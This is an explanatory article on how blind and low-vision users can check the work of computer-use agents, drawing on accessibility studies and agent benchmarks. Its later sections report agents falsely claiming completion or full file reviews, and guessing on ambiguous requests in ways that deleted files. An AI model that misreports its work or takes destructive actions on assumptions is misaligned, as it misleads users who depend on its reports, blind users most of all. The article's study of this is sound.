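# How blind and low-vision users can check what a computer-use agent did for them

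## Why is an agent's work harder to check without seeing the screen?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out requests by operating a graphical interface through clicks, keystrokes or commands to the interface's controls. If a user asks for the cheapest return flight from Austin to New York on certain dates, the agent might open a browser, fill in the search form, pick a flight and go through the checkout. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use tool were among the first commercial examples. Because agents work in the same programs that people use, they need no special arrangement with an airline or shop.

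Agents also make mistakes, and sometimes they report success anyway. Someone then has to check the result, such as whether a ticket is for the right day. Most makers of agents assume that the user can do this by looking at the screen. A blind user has to check in a slower way, ask another person, or trust the agent. Checking is slower because of what an interface is like for someone who uses it without looking.

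### How a screen reaches someone who cannot see it

Some blind and low-vision people see nothing, some can tell light from dark, and some can read large print through a narrow or blurred field of view. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI agents for blind people, cites the World Health Organization's estimate that at least 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment. Many of them need only reading glasses, so those who depend on special software to use a computer are a small part of the total.

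Blind users rely mainly on a screen reader, software that turns the interface into speech or braille. JAWS and NVDA are common on Windows, and VoiceOver is common on Apple devices. A screen reader works mostly from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the interface's elements with their roles, names and states, which exists alongside the visual display. It reads a dustbin icon as "Delete, button" if the developer gave the button that name. Otherwise, the user hears only "button" and has to guess what it does. Users navigate by keyboard, with Tab to reach the next control, the arrow keys to move line by line, and other keys to jump between headings or links. Practised users do this quickly, but the screen reader presents only one element at a time, so they have to remember the rest of the page or use more keystrokes to reach it. If a message appears elsewhere on the page, the screen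 reader announces it only if the developer marked it for announcement.

A refreshable braille display raises and lowers small pins to show the same text in braille, usually a few dozen characters at a time. It is better than speech for checking a spelling or an account number because the reader can stay on a character as long as necessary, but it doesn't show any more of the page at once than speech does.

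People with some useful sight may use a magnifier, which enlarges part of the screen. A full-screen magnifier shows a quarter of the screen at 2x magnification and a sixteenth at 4x. Someone using it to look at a chart may therefore miss an error message that appears in the corner of the screen.

### From one command to a whole errand

Software that operates a computer for blind people existed before today's agents. Savant, a research prototype from 2024, took a command in ordinary language, such as "set the margin to narrow", and worked out which control the user meant. It then ran the steps a screen-reader user would otherwise do by hand: open the ribbon, go to the Layout tab, open Margins, and choose Narrow. Eleven blind participants finished 18 of 22 tasks with Savant and 6 of 22 with the JAWS screen reader alone. Many of the failures with JAWS happened because the controls were in menus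 that participants had not thought to open. Savant carried out one action per command and then gave a short confirmation, for instance that the font size was now 12. Users had little to check because they had just named the one setting that changed, and a screen reader could read it back.

An agent chooses and performs many such actions in a loop. It takes in the current state of the interface as a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both. A language model picks the next action, the software performs that click or keystroke, and the agent takes in the new state before the next choice. The loop is similar across systems. In tests reported in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned one to three steps, requested a screenshot, performed one action and requested the next screenshot, for at most 50 steps. *Are We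 There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes OLLA, an agent built for a three-week diary study with eight blind people. At every turn, OLLA gives the model the user's command, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the recent history, and the run ends when the model outputs "done".

The model generates that "done" just as it generated the clicks before it. An agent's completion report is whatever it tells the user when it stops, from a single word to a full spoken summary. In the loop as described, the agent can send this report without outside confirmation.

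How easily a blind user can check an agent's work depends partly on where the agent runs. OLLA runs on the user's own Windows computer and acts on the user's own copies of Word or Excel. When it stops, the user can read the document with their usual screen reader and shortcuts. Other agents work in a browser on the provider's server, and the user follows along through a live picture of that browser. A sighted person would hardly notice the difference, but a screen reader can't find headings, buttons or prices in a picture. Unless the provider also sends the remote page's accessibility tree, or runs a screen reader on the server and sends its speech, the blind user has only the text that the agent writes in the chat. After a purchase, the user can still open the shop's site in their own browser and look for the order, but they can't check a half-filled form in the remote session this way.

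A local agent shares the machine with its user, and it opens windows and moves the keyboard focus as it works. The user may come back to find the screen reader speaking from the middle of a dialog they never opened, and they have to work out where they are before they can check anything.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Verification asymmetry is the extra burden a blind user faces, compared with a sighted user, in finding out whether the agent did the right thing. The burden is mostly time and effort, but it can also be a loss of privacy if the only quick check is to let a neighbour look at one's bank page. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3D modelling without sight, uses the term more narrowly, for the position of blind people who receive AI-generated visual content and cannot confirm on their own that it is accurate. The broader definition is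 more useful for agents, because a blind person can check much of what an agent does, though with more difficulty.

Reading a page in sequence takes longer than glancing at it. On a typical checkout page, a sighted user looks for the date, the total and the delivery address roughly where such pages usually put them, and ignores the rest. A screen-reader user has to navigate to each one. How long this takes depends on how the page is arranged as well as how much text it contains. *Sighted by Default* (2025), which tested a phone assistant that describes the surroundings to blind people, attributes information overload more often to how a system delivers information than to how much it delivers. It recommends designing for "serial auditory perception", meaning for listeners who receive one thing after another. By the same reasoning, a page that puts the total and the date first is quicker to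 check by ear than a shorter page that puts them further down.

An agent's work is also harder to check when the agent itself supplies the account of it. Kodandaram and colleagues describe a participant who wanted custom margins in Word. The agent did not find the setting and wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user who doubted this would open the Margins menu and see the entry. A screen-reader user can open the same menu and step through it, but first needs a reason to doubt the agent, and its report makes doubt less likely. More text from the agent does not solve this by itself. In the preliminary study for *Morae* (2025), with two totally blind and two legally blind participants, the browser agent kept a numbered list of its reasoning and actions that the user could read step by step. Such a list is accessible and can reveal a mistake. But if the model misread the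 page, the list may well contain the same misreading, and even a careful reader will find it consistent.

Users may also not know what other options there were. *Morae* gives the example of a request to put the cheapest sparkling water in the cart. Suppose the shop lists two packs at the same price, one plain and one lemon, and a third that costs more but is cheaper per litre. A sighted shopper who looks at the screen at the right moment can see that there was a choice to make, but a blind shopper who hears "I added the sparkling water to your cart" can't tell this from the message, even though it is true.

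The best evidence comes from outside computer use. Kim and colleagues had sighted researchers act as an AI assistant and describe 3D models, from prepared scripts, to ten blind or low-vision people. The participants asked questions, rebuilt each model in clay, and then had to specify one change to the design. The descriptions gave them a general impression but often lacked the detail they needed to specify the change, because it depended on features they had not known to ask about. Scoring only the descriptions' accuracy would have missed this problem. The study was small, and geometry is harder to put into words than a shopping cart, so the size of the effect will not carry over to computer use. But people who can ask an agent anything about its work will probably also miss details they don't know to ask about.

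Finally, some results are visual. One task in the A11y-CUA recordings is to make a bar chart in Excel from a list of books and the days it took to read them. A screen reader can read out the chart's title and the figures in the cells behind it, but it can't report whether the labels overlap or the legend covers the tallest bar. To check those details, the user needs a description from another person or another AI system, and that description may be wrong.

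Hu and colleagues argue that difficulties like these come from assumptions in how agents are designed. They say developers assume that users can quickly audit an agent's output, that mistakes are visible and easy to correct, and that the user and the agent perceive the same surroundings. When these assumptions fail, the agent acts on wrong information and the user gets no warning, which they call a silent failure. They base their case on 417 publications from 2012 to 2025, from which they drew 778 instances of tasks where technology assists blind people. Only 100 of these concern web pages, e-mail, PDFs and application interfaces, while about a third concern getting around safely on foot. The argument about assumptions is a good one, but the 778 cases add little support for it because they show what researchers have worked on and don't measure how often blind users miss errors.

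### What blind people do when they do the work themselves

For the A11y-CUA dataset, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday Windows tasks without an agent. The tasks included putting a ten-inch frying pan in a Walmart cart, making a playlist, and closing a frozen browser from the Task Manager. Sighted participants took 92 seconds per task on average and reached the required end state 99% of the time. Blind and low-vision participants took 211 seconds and reached it about 85% of the time. They had used screen readers for 14 years on average, so lack of practice does not explain much of the difference.

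The blind participants worked slightly faster than the sighted ones, at 0.85 actions a second against 0.79, but they needed more actions, about 179 keystrokes a task against 73 clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Tab and the arrow keys made up 72% of their keystrokes, so most of their effort went into navigation. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion with a finer analysis in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. They find that blind users spend the extra effort on navigation, not on selecting or typing, and that the two groups largely use the same methods, such as searching or editing. Their blind participants' traces also come from A11y-CUA, so this is not independent confirmation. But it fits the account of checking given above, because checking a finished page is nearly all navigation.

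Blind participants completed 94% of the tasks in system settings and 66% of those that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues class as workflows, which mostly run across several applications. Switching applications often reset the focus, and participants had to work out where they were each time. None of the eight blind participants completed one workflow task, recording a chosen area of the screen, because it called for keyboard shortcuts they did not know. All eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse. Long tasks across several programs are also the ones people would most like to hand to an agent. A blind user who then has to check the result in each of those programs faces the same difficulty.

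Several features of the study make the comparison less exact than the averages suggest. All the blind participants used the researchers' laptops over a remote connection, while five of the eight sighted participants used them in person. The researchers tested for delays and found no meaningful effect, but two blind participants tried personal shortcuts that did not work on the borrowed setup. Tasks were stopped after roughly eight minutes even if unfinished, which probably shortened the longest times. The analysis of interaction also leaves out the one participant who used a magnifier along with a screen reader, so the behavioural findings are about screen-reader users, and magnifier users remain almost unstudied. (A separate part of the paper tested the agent itself with a magnifier or only a keyboard, which is a different question.) None of these limitations seems large enough to erase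 a ratio of 2.3 to 1, but that ratio is for doing tasks. Nobody in the study checked someone else's work, and the ratio for that could be quite different.

The recordings also show how blind people check their work as they go, a habit Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call "verify-before-commit". Blind participants let the screen reader finish speaking before they acted, then repeated the action to confirm the outcome. They also checked which window was active and listened for words like "Saved", "Submitted" or "Added to cart". Sighted participants rarely repeated an action, because they could see that it had worked. The habit took extra time, but the researchers judged that it prevented premature and wrong actions. They describe it as consistent but give no count, so we don't know how often it caught a real error.

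The blind participants checked each step right after doing it, when they knew where the focus was and what should have changed. When an agent does the steps, the user misses those moments and can only inspect the result at the end, without having produced it. The participants' favourite technique, repeating an action to hear whether it worked, also works less well after delegation, because it is harmless for choosing a menu item but not for placing an order. Users would most want to confirm consequential actions, such as paying, submitting, sending and deleting, whose effects are hard or impossible to undo.

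### When a check is worth its cost

It may seem that a blind user should just take the extra time and check. A small calculation shows why a sensible person often would not. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss that the user avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

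This example uses hypothetical figures. An agent gets one job in ten wrong, so *p* = 0.1, and an unnoticed error takes half an hour to fix later, so *L* = 1,800 seconds. A sighted user checks the work with a five-second glance and would notice nine errors in ten, while a screen-reader user takes three minutes and would notice eight in ten.

| | Sighted glance | Screen-reader check |
|---|---|---|
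| Chance of finding an error (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 5 s | 180 s |
| Expected saving (*p* × *d* × *L*) | 162 s | 144 s |
| Does the check pay? | Yes | No |
| Smallest loss that justifies the check, at *p* = 0.1 | 56 s | 2,250 s |
| Lowest error rate that justifies it, at *L* = 1,800 s | 0.3% | 12.5% |

The two checks are almost equally good at finding errors, but the blind user's check takes much longer. That difference alone makes it rational for a blind user to leave errors in place that a sighted user catches, even though neither is careless or too trusting. The sighted user checks every job and loses 23 seconds per job on average: five for the glance and 18 for the errors it misses. The blind user loses an average of 180 seconds per job by not checking, and would lose 216 by checking every time.

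The row on the smallest loss shows which errors go unchecked. Neither user checks when a mistake would lose them half a minute, but both do when it would lose them three hours, as a wrong flight might, because even the three-minute check then saves 864 seconds on average. When the loss is between about one minute and about 37 minutes, only the sighted user checks. Many ordinary mistakes fall in that range, such as the wrong size in a cart, a meeting invitation with the wrong hour, or a form with last year's address.

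The causes of the asymmetry affect different terms in the formula. Serial reading raises *c*. Relying only on the agent's account lowers *d*, because whatever caused the agent's mistake can also make its account wrong, and the check will then miss the mistake. Not knowing the alternatives also lowers *d*. When the result is purely visual, *d* is close to zero for someone using only a screen reader, so saving time can't make the check worthwhile. Faster reading would therefore help a user check the shopping cart but not the chart.

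Some of the example's assumptions favour its conclusion. It gives both users the same *L*, but repairing an error also takes longer with a screen reader. If repair time increases by the ratio that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found for ordinary tasks, *L* becomes about 4,100 seconds for the blind user, the expected saving rises to 328 seconds, and the three-minute check becomes worthwhile. The blind user then catches the errors but spends three minutes checking each job, while the sighted user spends five seconds, so the disadvantage is in time instead of errors. The timing of the check also matters, because *L* is the loss that the user can still avoid. Once a non-refundable ticket is paid for, finding an error saves little, so for such steps a check before payment is far more useful than one after it.

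Better agents narrow the gap between blind and sighted users, and Hu and colleagues seem too pessimistic about this. They argue that general progress in agents won't take care of blind users' needs, because more autonomy and confidence can make matters worse for people who cannot detect errors. In the example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% reduces the blind user's average loss from 180 seconds per job to 18, and the sighted user's from 23 to about 7. Most people would put up with the remaining difference of 11 seconds per job. But the argument does hold for rare, serious errors. At a 1% error rate, checking is worthwhile for the blind user only when a mistake would waste more than six hours, so almost everything goes unchecked and the occasional serious mistake will come as a surprise.

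The formula also treats *p* as known, but the user has to estimate it from the errors they learn about. Someone who skips most checks learns of few errors and will tend to underestimate *p*, which makes the next check seem even less worthwhile. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind users sometimes thought AI systems were more reliable than they were. They attribute this to systems that give no accessible way to detect errors, rather than to poor judgement. Other users react in the opposite way. In the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. For them, the burden of checking meant delegating less, and a count of undetected errors does not include the work they never delegated.

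### Sighted users who do not look

Sighted people may not watch their agents either, since people delegate tasks in order to do something else. A sighted person who sends an agent off to shop and then answers e-mail in another window learns no more about the shopping than a blind person does. Watching can also take longer than doing the task. The unrestricted agent that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested, which ran on a model from 2025, averaged 325 seconds on tasks that sighted participants finished in 92. The researchers state that sighted users can easily follow an agent and take over from it, but they did not observe anyone doing so in the study.

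A good part of the gap is therefore a matter of degree, and comparing a blind user with a perfectly watchful sighted user exaggerates it. The value of 0.9 for a sighted glance is also generous, since someone glancing at a cart will not notice that the pan is nine inches wide instead of ten. But the example holds even with *d* at 0.3, when the glance takes five seconds and saves 54.

Sighted people often catch an agent's mistakes without having decided to check. For example, they return to the browser to do something else and see the wrong city in large type. A screen-reader user who returns to the same window hears its title and whatever element has the focus, perhaps "Continue, button", and won't notice the wrong city without looking for it.

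## How often does an agent report success when the task is wrong or unfinished?

Whether it is worth checking for a mistake like the wrong city depends on how often an agent makes one and still reports success. A false completion report is an agent's claim of success when the task is unfinished or done wrong. Two studies have followed blind people who used agents for their own tasks over a week or more, and only the older one counted false completion reports. Researchers have also counted them in newer agents, but those agents reviewed files, served customers or controlled robots. The rate for current agents working in ordinary programs is still an estimate.

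### A week of "completed" tasks

In the preliminary field study for *Morae*, a browser agent that pauses for the user's choices, four participants used a simpler agent for their own web tasks over one week. The simpler agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension that ran on GPT-4. The researchers instructed it not to complete purchases or delete stored documents without the user, so the study offers little evidence about mistakes in those steps.

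The participants entered 638 different queries, including 576 feasible tasks on 40 platforms. The rest were greetings, questions about what a program could do, and 28 impossible requests, such as one for a hotel room on the website of the retailer Target. The agent reported 484 of the feasible tasks complete and did not finish the other 92. Two annotators compared the reports with the screenshots and logs and found that 189 of the 484 results (39%) were correct.

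In 113 of the 295 wrong results, the agent plainly failed to do the task. In another 107, the user had left out something essential, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one, as with the equally cheap packs of sparkling water. The annotators counted all 75 as inaccurate, which is debatable, since some users probably got the option they would have chosen anyway.

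| What counts as wrong | Wrong results | "Completed" reports that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, missing details and arbitrary choices | 295 | 39% |
| Failures and missing details | 220 | 55% |
| Failures only | 113 | 77% |

The middle row is probably the fairest, because a flight search without a date is unfinished, but a shopper who asked for the cheapest water and got it has little reason to complain about the result. Even on the most lenient count, nearly a quarter of the "completed" reports were false.

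The arbitrary choices also matter because users usually did not know about them. In follow-up interviews, participants said they had not known that other valid options existed in 95% of the ambiguous cases. This figure is rough, since the study had only four participants and the paper does not give the number of cases. The exceptions were mostly cases where the user had left out a detail, such as the time of a meeting, and the agent had used the default. That makes sense, since users can recall what they left out of a request but would have to be told about other products.

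The participants still preferred having the agent. Each participant compared it with a screen reader alone on six of their own tasks, half of them ambiguous. They averaged 42 seconds per task and completed 40% of the tasks with the agent, compared with 217 seconds and 25% with the screen reader alone. The difference of 175 seconds is about the length of the hypothetical three-minute check in the earlier example, so a user who checked every result that thoroughly would save little or no time, though they might still complete tasks that they couldn't complete without the agent.

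### Three weeks in desktop programs

The OLLA diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, from September 2026, has more data and uses a more recent model. Its eight participants gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, most often Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Four annotators did each task themselves to establish the necessary steps, then judged the agent's recorded run.

GPT-5, the model that participants used, succeeded on 661 commands (52.5%). It partly completed another 431 (34.3%), carrying out at least one necessary step but not finishing. It failed on the other 166 (13.2%), making no useful progress or producing an incorrect outcome. The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, starting each time from a freshly opened application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on 43.9%, UI-TARS on 39.8% and Qwen3-VL on 37.9%. The difference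 between GPT-5 and Claude was not statistically significant.

These figures are success rates, and the paper does not report how many of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful runs ended with "done". Some did not, because the agent got stuck repeating an action. False completion reports therefore make up less than 47.5% of all runs.

The partly completed runs are the most likely to mislead a user. In those runs, GPT-5 completed 68% of the necessary steps on average before it went wrong, so a user who checks the document will find much of the requested work there. Success rates also ranged from 65% in Calculator to 35% in OneNote, partly because models sometimes followed the procedure for Word in OneNote, where the same command is in a different menu. A user who has learned to trust the agent in one program may therefore be wrong to trust it in another.

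### Mistakes that a quick check can miss

In 89 of the 431 partly completed runs, the agent dropped a constraint. An agent asked to set the font to Arial and the size to 14 would sometimes change only the font. When asked for a centred page number in the footer, it inserted the number on the right. A user who checks only whether the font changed, or whether there is now a page number, will conclude that the command worked. To catch the mistake, they have to check each part of their request separately, and with a screen reader each check takes its own keystrokes.

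Agents make a similar mistake when they replace the requested option with a common one. One user asked for a 3D pie chart and the agent inserted a flat one. *Morae* describes a comparable case in which OpenAI's Operator reported making a slide's background purple when it was light blue. One of the field-study participants had asked for light purple because it was their favourite colour when they could still see. Users can find a wrong font size with a screen reader, but few would think to look up the exact colour value of a slide they had just been told was purple.

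In some runs, the agent stopped one action before finishing. When told to save a Word file as a PDF, it opened the export option and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. Every step in its log would be correct, so the user would find the mistake very hard to spot there, but could easily discover that the file didn't exist by looking for it. Kodandaram and colleagues don't report how many runs failed this way. The same omission in an e-mail program would leave a finished message unsent, and the user might not find out until the recipient failed to reply.

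Agents also misjudged when to stop. This happened in 76 of the partly completed GPT-5 runs, a count that includes both stopping too early and not stopping at all. In one Excel run, the agent created the sheet the user wanted but did not recognise that it had finished, and kept adding sheets. In other cases, agents stopped when they reached the limit of the visible controls. For a 15 by 15 table in Word, they stopped at the edge of the small grid in the table menu and did not open the dialog for larger tables.

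The wrong claim that Word had no custom margins comes from the same difficulty with controls that are out of sight, which affected 128 of the 597 unsuccessful runs. The agent admitted that it had not done the task, so this isn't a false completion report. But it may be more harmful in the long run, because a user who believes the claim may never use the feature again. The claim is also harder to disprove than "done," because the user has to find the option itself rather than any one mistake.

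The study's success rates apply only to the tasks that participants chose to attempt. Some participants withheld banking tasks and passwords, or gave up on tasks that kept failing. Trouble with advanced formatting in Word, for example, put some of them off similar work in OneNote. If they mostly avoided tasks that would have failed, 52.5% overestimates the success rate for everything they might have wanted done. The study also covered no web applications and no low-vision users who rely on magnifiers. People who read part of the screen by eye would probably notice different mistakes, such as the light-blue slide, and miss others.

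### Ambiguous requests and longer tasks

The available tests give only limited evidence that agents newer than TaxyAI with GPT-4 have stopped guessing. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 computer tasks. The name refers to pursuing a goal blindly, not to blind users. Thirty of the tasks are ambiguous or lack a necessary detail. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading the contents, and the script they chose deleted all the files.

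On the ambiguous tasks, the models decided to go ahead on an assumption 74.0% of the time on average, and carried out the unwanted action in full 42.6% of the time. GPT-5, the model in the OLLA study, decided to go ahead on 86.6% of them. On another 30 tasks that were contradictory or impossible, the models decided to go ahead 87.4% of the time on average and carried out the action in full 28.9% of the time. The second figure is low partly because nearly half of those tasks can't be completed at all. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so these percentages are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, these results make it unlikely that the guessing in the *Morae* field study was peculiar to one browser extension.

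Longer tasks are harder for agents to finish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as preparing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and a company's rules. The best agent in June 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Its partial score, which gives credit for each part of a task done correctly, was 54.8%. On the short tasks of an earlier version of the benchmark, the same model scored 83.5%. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that its own model, Qwen-CUA-Max, completed slightly more tasks in full, 21.2%, with a partial score of 53.3%.

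OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra uses partial scoring, so it is not comparable with the 20.6%. It looks like a substantial improvement on the 54.8%, but it doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished, which matters more to a user who hears "done". An expense claim with the right total and a wrong account code would get a good partial score, but the employer may send it back.

The failures described in *OSWorld 2.0* resemble those in the diary study, although the models are newer and the tasks much longer. Agents lost track of stated requirements, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without verifying it. In the expense task, an agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, then submitted a claim that could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the agents' activity across models. However, the benchmark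 scores the final state of the computer, not whether the agent's closing message is true.

### How often the report itself is false

In 2026 several researchers measured how accurately agents report their own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents changed flights, processed returns and fixed phone problems in a simulation, and a program compared the final state with the correct one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, in 616 the agent finished by claiming an action that had not happened, such as a refund that was not in the database. In 753 the agent said it could not complete the task, and the rest were unclear.

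The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to justify the conclusion that the action had worked instead of checking whether it had. Agents reported nearly half of their failures as successes in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. This may be because the simulated customer in the telecom tasks could look at the state of the phone independently, though Advani does not claim this from a single example.

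Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a simpler question. They asked coding agents to review every file in a folder and describe what they had covered, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line of it. The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every model tested, at least 59% of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

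These studies mostly report the share of failures that agents present as successes. A user who has just heard "done" needs to know the share of success reports that are false. The table gives both, calculated from the published counts.

| Agents and tasks | Failures reported as successes | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|
| *Morae* field study, all 295 wrong results | 76% | 61% |
| *Morae* field study, the 113 plain failures | 55% | 23% |
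| Advani, airline and retail | 47% | 12% |
| Advani, telecom | 3% | 0.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues, explicit claims only | 53% | at least 53% |

The right-hand column's figure for Advani's runs is based on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of success. The figure for Smyth and colleagues is a minimum because 409 claims of success were false and at most 366 could have been true, since only 366 runs covered every file.

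The two shares can differ widely because the second also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If *s* is the share of tasks done correctly and *f* is the share of failures reported as successes, then

share of success reports that are false = (1 − *s*) × *f* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

This makes it possible to estimate the share of GPT-5's "done" messages that were false, which the OLLA paper leaves out. With the paper's success rate of 52.5% and an *f* of 47%, from Advani's counts for airline and retail tasks, the share would be about 30%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same *f* gives about 8% on the short benchmark tasks and 64% on the long ones. Customer-service agents may not be a good guide to *f* for computer use, so these estimates are imprecise. Even so, at the long tasks' success rate of 20.6%, most success reports are false if the agent reports more than about a quarter of its failures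 as successes.

*Morae* is the only one of these studies that counted false completion reports in a graphical interface, and its agent is years old. The newer counts come from agents that worked through text commands or direct connections to a database. An agent that works from screenshots can misjudge a result in more ways, so its reports could be less accurate. But many interfaces display a confirmation that the agent can read.

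### Why an agent reports "done" too early

An agent may falsely report success without believing that it finished the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move about and handle objects, found many false success reports from runs that had made no progress. It suggests that the agent may have misjudged the situation, or may usually end runs by reporting success, whatever has happened. The agents' behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

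Advani's second set of data covers older agents that worked with simulated shopping, payment and music apps and recorded "success" or "fail" when they finished. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time, so their reports carried no information and Advani had to leave them out. The other two recorded "success" in 76% of the failures for which they recorded anything, often after only looking things up, without changing anything in the app.

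Coding agents can also do the work correctly but put it in the wrong place. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". Its checks were real, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong branch (a parallel copy of the code) instead of the one under review, so the people waiting for them did not have them. A computer-use agent could make a similar mistake by adding an appointment to the wrong one of a user's two calendars. If the user asked whether it had saved the appointment, it would truthfully answer yes.

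### When errors become rarer

Some evidence suggests that the newest models judge their own results better. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, GPT-6 Astra correctly claimed success in 54 of 55 cases. Claude Opus did so in 36 of 37 with one set of control software and in 30 of 34 with another. It is unclear whether these totals count the agents' claims of success or their successful attempts, and only a count of claims would give a rate of false reports. If future computer-use agents reach a false-report rate of about 2%, that would be a great improvement, and it would also change how people check their work.

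Anyone who checks a poor agent's reports will soon find a false one. When 39% of reports are true, the chance of three true reports in a row is about 6%. When only 2% are false, a user could check 30 reports in full and still have a better than even chance of finding nothing wrong. The user would have spent time on 30 checks without finding an error, and would still have quite weak evidence that the agent is reliable, since 30 true reports in a row would not be very surprising even if nearly one report in ten were false.

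Stopping at that point can be sensible, but it can leave more errors unnoticed even though the agent has improved. In the earlier example, the blind user catches eight errors in ten by checking, and checking is worthwhile only when the agent's error rate is above 12.5%. At 13%, the user checks every job, and an unnoticed error remains in 2.6% of them. If the developer reduces the error rate to 11%, the user stops checking, and an unnoticed error remains in 11% of jobs, about four times as many as before. Unnoticed errors do not fall below the old level until the agent's error rate is below 2.6%.

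The user still gains a little from the change, because the average loss per job falls from 227 seconds to 198. If every mistake really lost the user half an hour, there would be no reason to object to the change. But the calculation assumes an ideally rational user, and none of these studies tracked whether people check less as an agent improves. Real users may do worse, because they don't know which mistakes will be minor. Someone who has stopped checking font sizes may also miss a mistake in a tax form, because the agent reports "done" in the same way after both tasks.

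## How do blind people already check what an AI tells them?

Blind people were catching mistakes in AI tools well before agents could shop or fill in forms for them. Phone apps that read their letters aloud and describe their photographs sometimes get things wrong, as do chatbots that answer questions about their documents. Most research on how users catch these mistakes covers descriptions and answers rather than actions. One study comes close to an agent's work because it involves an ordinary desktop program. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind screen-reader users working on spreadsheets with an AI tool of their choice, most often ChatGPT. Some analysed and charted World Bank inflation data for 162 countries, and the others added formulas and formatting to a marksheet for 100 students.

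Every participant checked the AI's output and said they never fully trusted it, but they still missed many errors. The accessibility website A11y Paradise, which summarises the paper, reports 18 errors. Fifteen were in visual tasks, such as a missing chart or cells in the wrong colour, and participants overlooked roughly half of those. These figures are second-hand, and with so few errors, the true share missed could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. They also come from two-hour sessions on tasks where accuracy was essential, with researchers watching, so people who check an AI's work at home, with other things to do, probably miss more.

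### Five ways to check

The most direct method is to inspect the spreadsheet itself. Participants read cells with the screen reader, sorted columns, searched with Find, and used Filter by Color, which hides every row without the chosen colour. Filtering lets them check colours with a screen reader. For example, if a user asked for failing marks in red, any passing mark that remains after filtering for red is an error. To find failing marks that the AI left uncoloured, the user has to filter again for cells with no colour. These checks use the data rather than the AI's account of it, so they can expose a wrong formula or a skipped row. They can't show that a chart has two legends or is partly cut off, both of which occurred in the study.

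Blind people can also use touch and sound to check what an AI tells them about physical objects. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, about apps that recognise objects and text through a phone's camera. One participant told canned beans from canned corn by shaking the cans. When an app identified another participant's item as possibly an ice pop, they knew from the cellophane and the shape that it was a pack of corn on the cob. A web page has nothing comparable to shake or feel, though touch can help with pictures. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which exploring images by touch, in layers, made blind people more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did.

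Participants in the spreadsheet study also questioned the AI that had done the work. They asked follow-up questions, requested its code or reasoning, or opened a new chat so that the first answer wouldn't influence the next one. Users can read the code to see which column a formula adds up. A new chat may expose a mistake by producing a different answer, but the model may well make the same mistake again. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with chatbots, warns that an AI that evaluates its own output may repeat the reasoning that caused the error.

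Ten of the 12 spreadsheet users felt more confident when they could see the model's reasoning, although their screen readers often skipped the controls that displayed it. That is useful only if their confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Its experiment, which was not specifically about blind users, asked people to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. Explanations written by a language model, which can themselves be wrong, made people faster but also made them rely on the answers more and detect fewer of the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the source document, which let people compare the answer with the source, also saved time, and the researchers considered them a good compromise.

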